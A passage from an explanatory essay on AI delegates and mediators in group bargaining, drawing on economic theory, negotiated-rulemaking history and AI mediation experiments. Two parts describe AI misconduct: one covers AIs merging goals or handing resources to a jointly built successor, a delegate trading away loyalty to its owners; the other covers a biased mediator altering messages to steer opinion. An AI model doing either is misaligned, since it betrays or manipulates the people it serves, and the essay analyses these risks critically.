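This matches Dixit and Olson's general finding that outcomes range from fully efficient to extremely inefficient, and that very small transaction costs are enough to prevent the efficient one. Even a cheap AI delegate might therefore fail to save the campaign, because transaction costs would have to be practically zero.

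Bargaining over clean air is difficult because nobody can exclude those who didn't pay. *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2011) shows that the problem remains even when owners can exclude others. In its example, two families on an island want an electricity cable. A good cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, while a poor one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. If they split the cost of the good cable, each family gains 8. But if one family refuses to take part, the other will buy the poor cable alone and later sell access for 10. The family that refused then gains 10, and the buyer gains 5. Each family therefore prefers to refuse while the other buys, but if both refuse, neither gets electricity.

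Delegates could try to prevent this with conditional pledges, under which each household pays only if all the others do. This works unless one household tells its delegate to ignore every offer. The others must then either go ahead without that household or give up a campaign that is still worth having. Ellingsen and Paltseva consider it uncontroversial that people can refuse to listen. They are less sure of another assumption they take from Dixit and Olson, that someone who walks away cannot first make an offer of their own.

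In *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining*, Hong and Lim (2016) had people play Dixit and Olson's game in the laboratory and found that the results fell short of full efficiency. Larger groups probably do worse. Healy (2007) notes in *Equilibrium Participation in Public Good Economies* that when players randomise over whether to join, an efficient outcome in the model becomes less likely as the number of players rises. Dixit and Olson's remedy is a form of coercion, which recalls Olson's point about compulsory union membership. A coalition of neighbours assembled by software still faces this participation problem, which a union has largely solved if it already has the right to bargain for a whole workplace.

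### Promises nobody can enforce

A deal that everyone accepts may still fail if one side can break it without penalty. This problem is central to the economist Daron Acemoglu's *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003). If bargaining worked in politics as it does in Coase's farm example, rulers and citizens would agree on whatever policies created the most wealth and then divide the proceeds. Acemoglu argued that they often cannot, because no outside power enforces contracts with the state the way courts enforce contracts between private parties.

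Suppose the government owns the factory, and residents accept higher emissions in return for ten annual payments into a health fund. In the second year the government can spend the money elsewhere, and the residents would have to sue it in courts whose judges it appoints. The residents also cannot buy out the ruling group, because once that group has stepped down, it cannot make its successors keep paying.

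The obstacle is much smaller when both sides answer to a court that neither controls. A private factory can put 10 million in escrow, where a third party holds it until the conditions are met. But many interest groups bargain with a party that can change the rules, as when a public-sector union negotiates with the government that sets its members' pay. A company with enough influence over the legislature can change the rules too.

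Krier hopes that public records of every negotiation would make breaking a promise more politically damaging, and that automated audits would expose corruption. Both would make a breach easier to see, which would deter a government that fears losing an election or a lawsuit but have little effect on one that doesn't.

The residents would be more reliably protected if they depended less on promises. They could sell permission one year at a time, for a million a year, and withdraw it if the money stopped. AI delegates would make such frequent renewals easy. Yearly permission would not help with harm that outlasts it, such as contaminated soil, and a government could still abolish the residents' right to refuse.

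### Ways round the theorems

Economists have found several exceptions to these impossibility results. In the simplest, an outsider covers the shortfall. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* cites a 1991 result by the economist R. Preston McAfee that a third party with no private knowledge can make trade efficient if the expected gains are large enough. For the factory and a single representative of the households, with values anywhere between 0 and 20 million, the subsidy would have to average at least 3.3 million. With 10,000 separate households, the households would need 44 million in total and the factory would pay at most 12 million, so taxpayers would have to pay the other 32 million for a gain of 4 million.

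Shared ownership is more promising. Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer showed in *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (1987) that partners with roughly equal shares can always transfer the whole business to whoever values it most. A partner who might end up either buying or selling has less reason to lie, since overstating the value risks paying too much and understating it risks selling for too little. A government could copy this by giving half of the extra emission rights to the factory and half to the neighbours. If harm and profit rise in proportion to emissions, half of the 4 million surplus would be gained even if the talks collapsed. But the neighbours would give up half their protection before the bargaining began, and they would still have to agree among themselves.

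Unions and employers usually negotiate over many issues at once, which gives them another way to limit false claims. A delegate cannot credibly claim that all of twenty issues are vital. If the rules let each side mark only five as top priorities, a false claim about canteen hours uses up a mark that the union needs for overtime pay. With enough separate issues and a shared idea of the total surplus, negotiators can get close to full efficiency. AI delegates could handle far larger packages than people can. But the theory is still developing. Figueroa and Skreta (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, extend the classical framework to just two assets and call even that a minimal departure. The parties also have much less to trade when they disagree over a single issue, such as a factory permit.

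Reputation works better for promises than for claims about how much a party values something. Everyone can see whether a factory paid, but nobody can prove that a household exaggerated how much it minded the smell. If a company's delegates made implausibly high claims across a thousand disputes, others might notice the pattern and could discount them. Repeated bargaining can also encourage stubbornness. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* observes that a party may accept failure in one round to win better terms in later ones.

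A final reply is that the theorems assume players who calculate their best strategy, and people often don't. If both sides in the price-naming game simply stated their true values, every worthwhile deal would go through, and developers might train AI delegates to do this. But when one side is honest, the other can gain by bluffing. Against an honest seller, a buyer does best to offer two thirds of the true value, which raises the buyer's average gain by a third. An interest group that understood this would want a delegate that bluffed. More capable agents may therefore behave more like the theory's calculating players than human negotiators do, and lose deals that people would have made.

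### Agents that can read each other's code

Unlike human representatives, software can show another party exactly how it will decide. Suppose that each side in the factory dispute can spend 1 million on an expert report attacking the other's case, and that a report shifts 1.5 million of the settlement to the side that commissions it. If neither side commissions one, each gains 2 million. If only one side does, it gains 2.5 million and the other gains 0.5 million. If both do, each gains 1 million. Each side does better by commissioning a report whatever the other does, so both will, even though each would gain more if neither did.

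Now suppose each side submits a program that can read the other side's program before acting. Both submit the same one: "If the other program is identical to this one, commission no report; otherwise commission one." Because the programs are identical, neither side commissions a report, and both save the money. A side that switched to a different program would face a hostile report and get at most 1 million, so neither has a reason to switch. The game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz named this a program equilibrium in 2004.

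The method is fragile in this form because changing a single character would make the programs stop cooperating. Researchers have designed programs that instead try to prove how the other program will behave, but nobody can produce such a proof for a language model with billions of parameters. It is more practical to put the commitment in a short piece of ordinary code outside the model, such as a rule that releases money from escrow when a monitor reports clean air. Each side must also be sure that the code it has read is the code that runs. The secure hardware that ARIA is funding can be used to confirm this.

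Inspecting an AI agent helps far more with broken promises than with hidden values, because households that expected the factory to read their agent's mandate could write a false limit into it first.

Binding commitments can also conflict, because each side has a reason to commit first so that the other has to give way. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation concerned with conflict between advanced AI systems, argues that greater intelligence does not remove this danger. Two reasonable agents can still disagree about what division is fair or whether a threat is a bluff. Choosing which idea of fairness to use requires another bargain, in which some gain and others lose.

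Humans already differ in this way. The Center cites experiments in which one player proposes how to split a sum, and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. Average offers from Western students were usually between 42 and 48 per cent, while averages across fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25 to 57 per cent. Agents from separate developers might likewise learn different habits in training. The Center is concerned with catastrophic conflicts such as wars, whereas a failed factory deal would only leave emissions unchanged.

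Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about advanced AI, has suggested a more radical way for AIs to cooperate, one that humans have no equivalent of. Two AIs could rewrite their goals into a single compromise and each check that the other had done so, or they could jointly build a successor with the compromise goals and hand their resources over to it. Once two agents wanted the same thing, neither would have a reason to cheat the other.

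In the factory dispute, a merged agent would still need the true figures, and each delegate would have a reason to exaggerate its side's stake before the merger. The delegates would also have to negotiate the compensation and how much weight to give each side's interests, so much of the original bargaining would remain. Merging the agents would not reduce the conflict between the households and the factory. A delegate that traded away its loyalty to its owners would be efficient only by the standard of its new goals, and the owners would have good reason to withdraw its authority.

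## The case that it would strengthen those who already hold power

Some critics worry more about the deals that succeed than about the failures other sceptics fear, because an agreement that leaves both sides better off can still give one of them almost everything. Their argument begins with the rights each side holds before they negotiate.

In the factory example, the neighbours could refuse higher emissions. Under Nash's solution, the factory pays them 10 million, and each side ends up 2 million better off. If the law instead let the factory emit as much as it likes, the neighbours would have to offer at least 12 million to stop it. Clean air is worth only 8 million to them, so no deal would be possible.

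| Who holds the right | Payment | Factory | Households | Total | Emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The neighbours may refuse | 10 million to the households | +2 million | +2 million | +4 million | Rise |
| The factory may emit | None | +12 million | −8 million | +4 million | Rise |

As in Coase's cattle example, the law changes neither what happens nor the total gain. But it does change how much the households end up with, by 10 million in total or 1,000 each, and no delegate could win that back for them.

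Krier accepts this, calling the allocation of starting rights "a constitutional choice, not a technicality". He would begin with the rights that centuries of court decisions have produced and leave changes to democratic politics. But he thinks today's democratic systems are slow and captured, though he expects agents to improve them. Until they do, whoever has captured those systems can influence the starting rights.

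### What a low price means

The price a group will accept also depends on how much money it has, so pollution might still go to poor areas even if residents could bargain. Krier complains that a multinational is more likely to get away with a polluting plant in a Brazilian favela than in the Hamptons, and he hopes that instant coalitions of residents would change this. But suppose the smoke would do equal damage to health in two towns of 10,000 households. Families in the richer town would want 5,000 each to put up with it, while families in the poorer town, many of them behind on the rent, would accept 600. A company that could build in either town would have to pay 50 million in the richer one and 6 million in the poorer one. Even if both coalitions were perfectly loyal and reported these prices accurately, the smoke would go to the poorer town.

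Economists hesitate to call this wrong because the poorer families prefer the deal to no deal. The critics reply that the figure of 600 reflects those families' need for cash as much as their tolerance of the smoke.

A household can also demand more to give up clean air than it would pay to secure it, for two reasons. Its income limits what it can pay but not what it can demand, and people tend to value something more when they already have it, which psychologists call the endowment effect. Suppose the households would demand 13 million to accept the smoke but could raise only 5 million to prevent it. If they hold the right, the factory's 12 million is too little and emissions stay low. If the factory holds the right, the households' 5 million is too little and emissions rise. In this case, who starts with the right affects how much smoke there is as well as who gets richer. Krier recognises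 both effects, and leaves open whether agents should correct for the endowment effect or represent it faithfully.

### Who can afford to wait

Even when the neighbours have the right to refuse, an equal split of the surplus is only a benchmark. Ariel Rubinstein's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982) shows how patience affects the division. In the model, two sides take turns proposing a split, and each round of delay makes the surplus worth less to them. A side with a discount factor of 0.95 values a sum received next round at 95 per cent of the same sum now.

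Whoever makes a proposal offers just enough that the other side gains nothing by waiting. Let *x* be the share the factory keeps when it proposes and *y* the share the households keep when they propose. With discount factors *d*1 for the factory and *d*2 for the households, 1 − *x* = *d*2·*y* and 1 − *y* = *d*1·*x*. Solving the two equations gives:

*x* = (1 − *d*2)/(1 − *d*1·*d*2)

If the factory makes the first offer and has a discount factor of 0.95, while the households have 0.8, the factory keeps 0.2/0.24, or about 83 per cent, of the 4 million surplus. It pays the households 8.67 million and keeps 3.33 million. The households accept immediately because they would gain nothing by holding out. Letting them make the first offer raises their share only from 17 to 21 per cent. If they were as patient as the factory, they would get 49 per cent even when moving second.

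Tireless agents do not solve this problem, because the people they represent are still impatient. A family that needs money by Friday can't wait longer just because its delegate can haggle all night. Faster bargaining doesn't help much either. If delegates exchanged offers almost instantly, moving first would stop mattering, but the factory would still get about 81 per cent if both sides were as impatient as before.

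The factory may also be able to move. If it could earn 3 million in another town, that figure would become its disagreement point, and the payment under Nash's solution would fall from 10 million to 8.5 million. Cheap agents could make such alternatives easier to find. A company could send agents to twenty towns at once, while its neighbours would still have only one factory to bargain with.

The model assumes that both sides know the surplus and each other's patience, which real groups seldom do. It also treats the households as a single bargainer. Still, it identifies a source of advantage that better representation would not remove.

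### Cheap agents for both sides

Cheap agents lower bargaining costs for the factory as well as for scattered households. Optimists hope the agents will overcome the obstacles Olson described and bring those households into negotiations. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways in which agents could divide people: whether they have one, how good it is, and how many they can run.

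Access to an agent depends on price, language, digital skills and knowing how to use it. Agents also differ in quality, which includes reasoning, speed, reliability, temperament and access to outside tools and data. Sharp and colleagues expect reasoning and tools to matter most for inequality. Having more agents helps because they can try different approaches at the same time, although adding near-identical copies soon brings little benefit. Sharp and colleagues expect most people to get basic agents, but they expect access to the most valuable uses to remain unequal.

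Whether a general fall in the price of agents helps the weaker side depends on how the work agents do affects each side's share of the surplus. Suppose each share is proportional to that work. The factory spends 90,000 on agents and the households spend 10,000, so the factory gets 90 per cent of the surplus. If agents become a hundred times cheaper and neither side changes its budget, both get a hundred times as much work done and the factory still gets 90 per cent.

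But sometimes having any competent help matters more than having the best. If a permit application contains one serious error, a cheap agent that finds it may do the households as much good as an expensive one. Price cuts therefore help most with tasks that have a natural limit, such as checking a document, and least where the two sides try to outwit each other.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) makes a similar concession. It cites early evidence that weaker agents lose to stronger ones in negotiation, but leaves open whether this would be more troubling than existing inequality. It also argues that agents could greatly reduce the power of online platforms over their users. Sharp and colleagues likewise suggest that agents could help people with little money, for example by filling in benefit forms or spotting deceptive prices.

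Even if every group had an equally capable agent, groups with more expertise of their own would still have an advantage. A company has lawyers who can check an agent's draft and engineers who know what the emissions figures mean. Households with nobody to ask must rely on the agent itself, so they suffer more when it makes a mistake or the service stops.

### Agendas and suppliers

A loyal and skilful delegate can also lose because of the order of business. Suppose the factory's neighbours must choose between a cash payment, a filter on the chimney and a ban on night work, and they fall into three equally large camps:

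| Households | Preferred order |
|---|---|
| Far from the factory | Cash, filter, quiet nights |
| Near the chimney | Filter, quiet nights, cash |
| Along the delivery road | Quiet nights, cash, filter |

Two of the three camps prefer cash to the filter, two prefer the filter to quiet nights, and two prefer quiet nights to cash. If delegates vote honestly on two options at a time, whoever schedules the votes can choose the winner. To get cash, the scheduler first puts the filter against quiet nights, which the filter wins, and then puts the filter against cash. If the filter faced cash first, cash would win that vote and then lose to quiet nights. A company that ran the negotiating platform could use this power without changing any votes. It could also leave an option, such as moving the chimney, off the list.

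The companies behind the agents have another kind of power, because few firms can afford to train the most capable models. Sharp and colleagues point out that cloud providers, software platforms and financial institutions also control many of the services that agents need. If the households' delegate cannot open the emissions database, it has little to bargain with. Users who rent a model have limited control over updates and can lose access. A group can avoid some of this dependence by downloading an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are publicly available, but it then needs its own computers and engineers.

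Krier expects competition to keep suppliers in check, because switching agents should be very easy and network effects are weaker than in social media. That is plausible for an agent hired for one dispute, but less so for one that has spent five years learning what a family cares about, unless the family can take what it has learned to another supplier.

The company that supplies the model can influence deals even if it favours neither side. If both sides' agents run on a model that tends to treat the midpoint between opening demands as fair, the side with the more extreme opening demand would do better in every dispute. No single group could see this pattern from its own negotiation.

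*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the concern to whole societies. It argues that economies and states serve people partly because they need people's labour and cooperation, and that AI could erode this need gradually, without any sudden seizure of power. For example, if a strike would cost an employer 10 million but AI systems can keep half the work going, the strike would cost only 5 million, and the union's delegate could threaten only half the loss. Governments could also come to need less cooperation, because officials can refuse or delay an unlawful order, whereas agents built to follow instructions may carry it out. These are forecasts about a much wider use of AI than bargaining, and no experiment on delegates can confirm them.

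### When associations bargained for everyone

Critics can also appeal to history, because human representatives have negotiated for large groups for generations. One precedent is corporatism, in which the state recognises a few large associations and makes policy with them. *Still the Century of Corporatism?* (1974), by the political scientist Philippe Schmitter, defines it as a system in which each association has a monopoly on representing its part of society, often with compulsory membership, and in return accepts some state control over its leaders and demands. In post-war Austria and Sweden, national federations of unions and of employers negotiated or coordinated wages across much of the economy.

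In *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), Olson offered a reason why this might work well. If a union's members earn 1 per cent of national income, they bear roughly 1 per cent of any damage they do to the economy. A demand that wins them 1 million is worth making even if it costs the country almost 100 million. A federation whose members earn half of national income would drop the same demand once the cost to the country reached 2 million. Olson called such broad organisations "encompassing". Lars Calmfors and John Driffill found some support for the idea in 1988. In the industrial countries they compared, employment tended to hold up better where wage bargaining was either very centralised or very decentralised than where it was in between. Later studies found the pattern less consistent.

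Even broad federations served their members better than they served outsiders. Unemployed people, temporary workers and people caring for relatives at home often had no comparable organisation, and the recognised associations had little reason to make room for rivals.

Cheap AI delegates could produce the opposite structure. If a coalition costs almost nothing to form, a town might end up with hundreds of narrow ones, each bearing only a small share of the harm it causes. Combining them into a single federation would restore the incentive for moderation, but it would also restore the monopoly.

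### The American experiment with negotiated rules

The United States tried a more direct form of bargaining between interest groups in negotiated rulemaking. Normally an agency drafts a regulation, invites comments and then decides. In negotiated rulemaking, representatives of the affected groups first try to agree on a draft with the agency. The lawyer Philip Harter championed the idea in 1982. According to *In Memory of Phil Harter* (2023), his design required an impartial mediator and, unless the participants agreed otherwise, the consent of all of them. An agency negotiator could explain what the agency would probably do if the talks failed, so everyone knew their disagreement point.

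Congress endorsed negotiated rulemaking in 1990. The Congressional Research Service's *Negotiated Rulemaking* notes that the procedure had support from both parties, along with doubts about whether it sped up rulemaking or reduced lawsuits. *Assessing Consensus* (Coglianese, 1997) tested both claims. Of the 47,603 final rules that federal agencies completed between 1983 and 1996, 35 (0.07 per cent) were negotiated. At the Environmental Protection Agency, which used the procedure most, the twelve completed negotiated rules took an average of 1,013 days, compared with 1,108 days for a group of the agency's other substantial rules. Including three negotiated rules that were still pending raised their average to at least 1,129 days, longer than that of the comparison group.

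Opponents took six of the twelve rules to court. By comparison, about a quarter of all EPA rules were challenged in court, according to Government Executive's *Study* (1998), a news report on the research. A fairer comparison is with the agency's most significant rules, about 35 per cent of which ended up in court, according to Coglianese. If each of twelve rules had a 35 per cent chance of a lawsuit, six or more would be challenged about a fifth of the time by chance. The figures are therefore better evidence that negotiation failed to prevent lawsuits than that it caused them.

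Supporters had claimed a dramatic improvement because they believed that opponents normally challenged 80 per cent of EPA rules. Coglianese traced this figure to speeches by an EPA administrator and found no agency analysis to support it.

The details of the lawsuits matter more for AI delegates than the averages do. One much-praised negotiation produced an agreement to cut pollution from a power station near the Grand Canyon. Five water and irrigation districts that bought the station's electricity had taken no part in the talks, and they sued because they expected higher bills. A trade association representing about 200 fuel-haulage companies had no seat on the committee that negotiated standards for cleaner petrol. It later sued over a rule that made its members liable for fuel that failed those standards.

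Two oil companies also sued over the petrol rule, although an industry association and other oil firms had supposedly represented them. One objected to its assigned baseline, and the other to limits on the composition of fuel. An AI delegate for an entire industry could make the same mistake by agreeing to terms that suit most members but cause a serious problem for one.

In a survey of participants that Coglianese cites, 35 per cent said that at least one affected interest was missing from the negotiations, and 12 per cent said they had to press the EPA to include them. The survey covered only people who got in, so these figures may understate how often groups were left out.

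Taking part also required a lot of money and time. Industry groups spent an average of nearly $700,000 on each negotiation. A lawyer for an environmental group spent 30 full days negotiating a rule on wood stoves and estimated that ordinary written comments would have taken three. The optimists' best reply to this history is that AI could substantially reduce the money and time needed. Inexpensive AI searches might also have found the fuel hauliers before they sued.

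Harter disputed the results, objecting to how Coglianese measured time and pointing out that a change in the law had delayed one of the rules. Coglianese answered that he measured only from when agencies announced their plans to negotiate, and that new laws delay ordinary rules too. Harter later argued that negotiation produced better rules, but Coglianese (2001), in *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking*, replied that he had no credible evidence for this. Laura Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin gave supporters better evidence in 2000, when they found that participants in negotiated rulemaking rated the process and its results more highly than participants in ordinary rulemaking did. But participants' satisfaction doesn't show whether the process served people who were left out. *Reg Neg Redux* (2014) still describes negotiation as a workable addition to ordinary rulemaking, though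 agencies seldom use it.

None of this research measured whether powerful groups got better terms, so it supports the critics only indirectly. The outsiders in these cases were water districts, a trade association and, in a trade dispute over the petrol rule, the governments of Venezuela and Brazil. All of them could afford a lawyer. People who couldn't afford one would rarely appear in a count of lawsuits, even if they lost more.

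### What might stop an advantage from growing

The most obvious remedy is public provision, such as Krier's vouchers. Sharp and colleagues discuss a stronger version called universal basic agency, which would treat access to a good enough agent as a requirement of justice for every citizen. They warn that a government that relied on one supplier could lock everyone into that supplier's product and weaken competition. The government would also have a conflict of interest whenever it bargained with residents whose agent it supplied. Letting groups spend public money on any qualified supplier would reduce both problems.

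Another proposal is to certify agents and let them negotiate only with agents of similar ability. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* lists this among the suggested remedies but says an easy solution is unlikely. Even with equally capable agents, the factory would still be better able to wait than the households. Money would help the households with that more than a better model would. Unions, for example, have strike funds so that members can hold out without wages. If a public loan raised the households' discount factor from 0.8 to 0.95, their share in Rubinstein's model would rise from 0.67 million to 1.95 million, even if the factory made the first offer.

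Reserved seats would address the gaps in negotiated rulemaking, but under a unanimity rule each added seat is another veto, and large groups already struggle to agree when every member has one. An interest group could instead have the right to receive notice, see the draft and put objections on the record, but not to block the deal. Reserved seats can also become monopolies like those corporatism created. Periodic elections and a way for members to replace their representative would make this less likely.

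An expiry date lets a group bargain again after circumstances change, but its value depends on what happens if the new talks fail. The neighbours recover their right to refuse if the factory must then return to its original emissions, but if the old terms continue, the factory has no reason to improve them. Even a full return to the original rights may come too late if half the town now works at the factory. Krier also notes that constant renegotiation of property rights would discourage investment. A factory is unlikely to install equipment that takes fifteen years to pay for itself if its permission lasts only five years.

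A right to reopen a deal is more selective. The neighbours could use it if a health study found more damage than either side had expected, or if someone who suffered a serious loss had not been notified. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that someone reopens the deal before emissions rise, cancels it and leaves the payment with the households. The factory's expected gain then falls from 12 million to 9.6 million, the households' expected loss falls from 8 million to 6.4 million, and the payment under Nash's solution is 8 million. Each side's expected gain from the deal drops from 2 million to 1.6 million. The households might reasonably give up 0.4 million for protection against a much larger loss. But an unlimited right to reopen would favour whichever side could afford to keep renegotiating, so the agreement would need to name the grounds in advance.

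None of these measures changes the starting rights, which were worth 10 million to the households. A public vote could set those rights. People who lose a vote can at least see how the decision was made and campaign to reverse it, whereas few could follow thousands of messages between two language models. But the result would depend on who may vote. The 10,000 neighbouring households would probably give themselves the right to refuse, while a whole region might let the factory emit, because most voters would share in the jobs and taxes without breathing the smoke. Voting on a general rule before anyone knew where the next factory would go would make it harder for people to vote in their own interest, but the rule might not suit every place it applied to.

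## The case for a neutral mediator instead of rival advocates

Two advocates who hide their clients' limits from each other can miss a deal that both clients want. Some researchers would therefore replace the advocates with a single AI mediator that acts for neither side. Human mediators often meet each side privately, in a caucus, before suggesting a settlement. People may tell the mediator things in a caucus that they would never tell the other side.

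### How the Habermas Machine works

The main early example is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. It takes its name from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Small groups use it to discuss questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

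1. Each participant privately writes a short opinion.
2. A language model drafts a set of possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, and the system counts these predictions as votes.
4. Participants rank the leading drafts themselves and privately criticise the winner.
5. The system uses the criticisms to write new drafts, and the participants vote again.

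The votes record the order of people's preferences, but not how strong those preferences are or how much anyone stands to lose. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that adding up scores for strength of feeling might reward people who exaggerate.

Suppose the factory pays 10 million and the mediator must propose how the 10,000 households should share it. An equal split gives each household 1,000, far less than each of the 1,000 nearest households loses. Paying 4,600 to each near household and 600 to each distant one would leave every household 200 better off. But the equal split would win a ranked vote between the two plans by nine to one. To prevent this, the mediator's designers would have to forbid plans that leave anyone worse off, or give the nearest households a separate vote.

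### What the experiments found

Tessler and colleagues ran their experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. To compare the machine with human mediators, they formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to mediate. These mediators received training and a bonus for each statement their group preferred, but they were not professionals. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at including minority views.

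The groups also became less divided. The majority's lead over the minority grew by about eight percentage points on average, equivalent to a 60–40 split becoming 64–36. In the first of three main samples, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Agreement did not change in another 75 groups, whose members read one another's opinions without a mediator. But opinions also converged in rounds where the human mediator's statement beat the machine's, so private mediation may matter more than whether the mediator is an AI.

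A search for agreement could easily drown out a minority, but the revised statements gave the minority view more weight than its share of the group. In divided groups, an average of 29 per cent of members held the minority view. An automated analysis of the texts found that the first statements gave this view a weight of 29 per cent and the revised ones 36 per cent. Participants' own opinions still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

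Tessler and colleagues repeated the experiment with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Views moved in a consistent direction on five of nine questions, but not at all on Brexit. In all these experiments, people gave up nothing by endorsing a statement, whereas a household that endorses a settlement gives up its right to refuse the smoke.

### Trials since then

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) came closer to bargaining by having groups of three divide a real charity budget, in two studies with 879 participants and $7,200 at stake. AI facilitators did not significantly increase consensus, but people preferred having them, mainly because the discussion felt more inclusive. Neither surveys nor transcripts showed that people took part more equally, and the facilitators measurably steered the groups. Because the money was for charity, participants also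 had less reason to fight over it than people bargaining for themselves.

Results from disputes are more encouraging. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) compares AI and human mediators in conflicts between buyers and sellers. The AI suggested trade-offs more often. When both sides had a lot to gain from trading concessions, sellers got more valuable agreements with the AI than with a human, although the statistical evidence for this is fairly weak. Sellers also wrote less emotionally after the mediator stepped in.

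Public use of AI deliberation has shown how hard it is to write a consensus statement that is both agreeable and specific. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a website where AI agents interview their users, then deliberate for them by writing and ranking statements, with a ranked vote to pick the winner. The site had hosted 140 deliberations by May 2026. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a consensus statement, using two AI models as judges. The site's own method best matched the agents' views, but the judges gave it only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for whether a policymaker could act on the result. A single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9, but matched the agents' views less well. A factory settlement would need to be specific because it has to name a sum.

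*Supercooperation*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's report on a July 2026 workshop in Seoul, describes a more cautious use of AI. Team Mirai, a Japanese party that won eleven seats in the lower house in February 2026, uses AI to turn citizens' problems into draft policies. The party takes no position on divisive issues and puts them to a direct vote. Workshop participants voted on 33 statements and agreed most widely with a prediction that most of today's AI tools for cooperation would fail under real political pressures.

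### Proposals that keep secrets

A mediator's main advantage in bargaining is that it can learn both sides' secrets without passing them on. Suppose ending night deliveries would cost the factory 0.5 million and be worth 1.5 million to the households. Rival delegates might never discover this, because a factory that admitted how cheap the change was would get less in return for it, and households that admitted how much they wanted it would have to give up more. A mediator that knew both figures could add the change to the deal, which would raise the surplus from 4 million to 5 million. A payment of 9 million would then leave each side 2.5 million ahead instead of 2 million.

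The mediator can also ask each side privately whether it accepts a proposal, and announce only whether both accepted. If the factory agreed to pay 11 million but the households refused, the households would not learn that the factory had agreed.

A mediator's proposal can still reveal one side's limit to the other. If the factory's limit is 12 million and it knows that the mediator always proposes the midpoint between the two limits, it can work out from a proposed price of 10 million that the households' limit is 8 million. The mediator could reveal less by drawing a price at random from the range that both sides would accept. The factory would then learn only that the households' limit was no higher than 10 million.

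*Who Should Know What?* (2026) compares mediation with direct talks between AI agents, using four language models and 30 simulated markets. When the mediator had complete information about what the goods were worth to each side, its proposals came close to the largest possible total gain. When it had little or only coarse information, agents that negotiated directly did better, because they could learn from each other as they talked. The experimenters supplied the mediator's information, so it did not have to rely on parties who might lie.

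### Advocates with a mediator between them

A group could also have both an advocate and a mediator. *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes an arrangement where each side confides in its own AI delegate. The delegates communicate through a neutral system, run by a trusted third party, that searches for terms everyone would like. Each delegate then takes the proposal back to its side and explains the trade-offs and how hard it would be to get more. A delegate consults its side sooner if an important question comes up that it cannot confidently answer.

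Researchers have built parts of such a system. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) explores how to train agents to stand in for people in groups of three to five, with a mediator similar to the Habermas Machine. Forethought says the security needed for high-stakes negotiations does not yet exist, and suggests starting with matters such as the office thermostat.

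Both sides would still have a reason to lie to the mediator. If it splits the difference between the limits they report, households that claim 11 million instead of 8 million raise the price from 10 to 11.5 million. If the factory also claims a limit of 9 million, the mediator finds no possible deal. Confidentiality keeps the other side from exploiting an honest party, but each side can still profit by misreporting its limit to shift the proposal. Myerson and Satterthwaite's impossibility proof therefore also applies to mediators.

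Forethought accepts that parties will sometimes gain by lying, and hopes to design mediators so that the gains are rarely large or so that parties cannot easily tell when lying would help. The Habermas Machine has no such protection and relies on people to state their views sincerely. Tessler and colleagues warn in their 2026 paper that some participants may learn to manipulate it through repeated use.

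An AI auditor could check some of the claims. In Forethought's version, it would examine an organisation's confidential records, answer questions that both parties had agreed on, and then delete the data. This would constrain the factory more than its neighbours, because the factory's accounts show much of what it would earn from higher emissions, but there is no comparable record of how much a family dislikes smoke.

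### Mediating the choice of agents

A mediator could also step in before negotiations begin. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, argue that parties who choose their own agents can end up worse off than if they had chosen together. In their example, two parties to a contract negotiation each choose between an expensive model and a cheap one, and one party can also add a market-price tool that strengthens its bargaining position. Each party does better with the cheap model whatever the other does, and the party with access to the tool always gains by using it. As a result, each gets a payoff of 3.90, when they would have had 3.91 and 4.23 if both had used the expensive model without the tool.

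If a platform banned the tool, the total would rise from 7.80 to 8.47, although the party that lost it would fall from 3.90 to 3.85. The mediator could instead subsidise better choices, recommend a compatible pair of agents, or control what each party learns before choosing. In the factory dispute, it might forbid both sides from commissioning the hostile expert reports, which cost each side a million and cancel each other out.

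Madmon and Tennenholtz also used average results from earlier bargaining experiments with 13 language models to calculate which models two self-interested parties would choose. Limiting both parties to Google's Gemini models raised their combined gains by about 11 per cent. Recommending pairs of models, with vouchers if both parties complied, raised combined gains by about 30 per cent, and the vouchers cost about a tenth of the original gains.

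The Gemini restriction had to exclude one outdated model as well, because both parties could otherwise have settled on it and done worse than with no restriction. The restriction also makes both sides dependent on one supplier, which is one of the dangers critics see in AI delegates generally. Nobody has yet tested either scheme with real parties choosing their agents.

### Why a weak group may want a partisan

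Defenders of rival advocates worry about giving one system so much influence. If the factory's delegate misstates the evidence on smoke, the households' delegate can object, but there is no opposing delegate to challenge a biased mediator. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) models an AI that alters the messages people exchange, and finds that the effect of its bias grows as they form opinions together. For example, suppose people base one fifth of their view on their original opinion and four fifths on what they hear, and the AI shifts every message one point towards the factory on a 100-point scale. Average opinion ends up four points closer to the factory, because people keep passing on views that the AI has already shifted.

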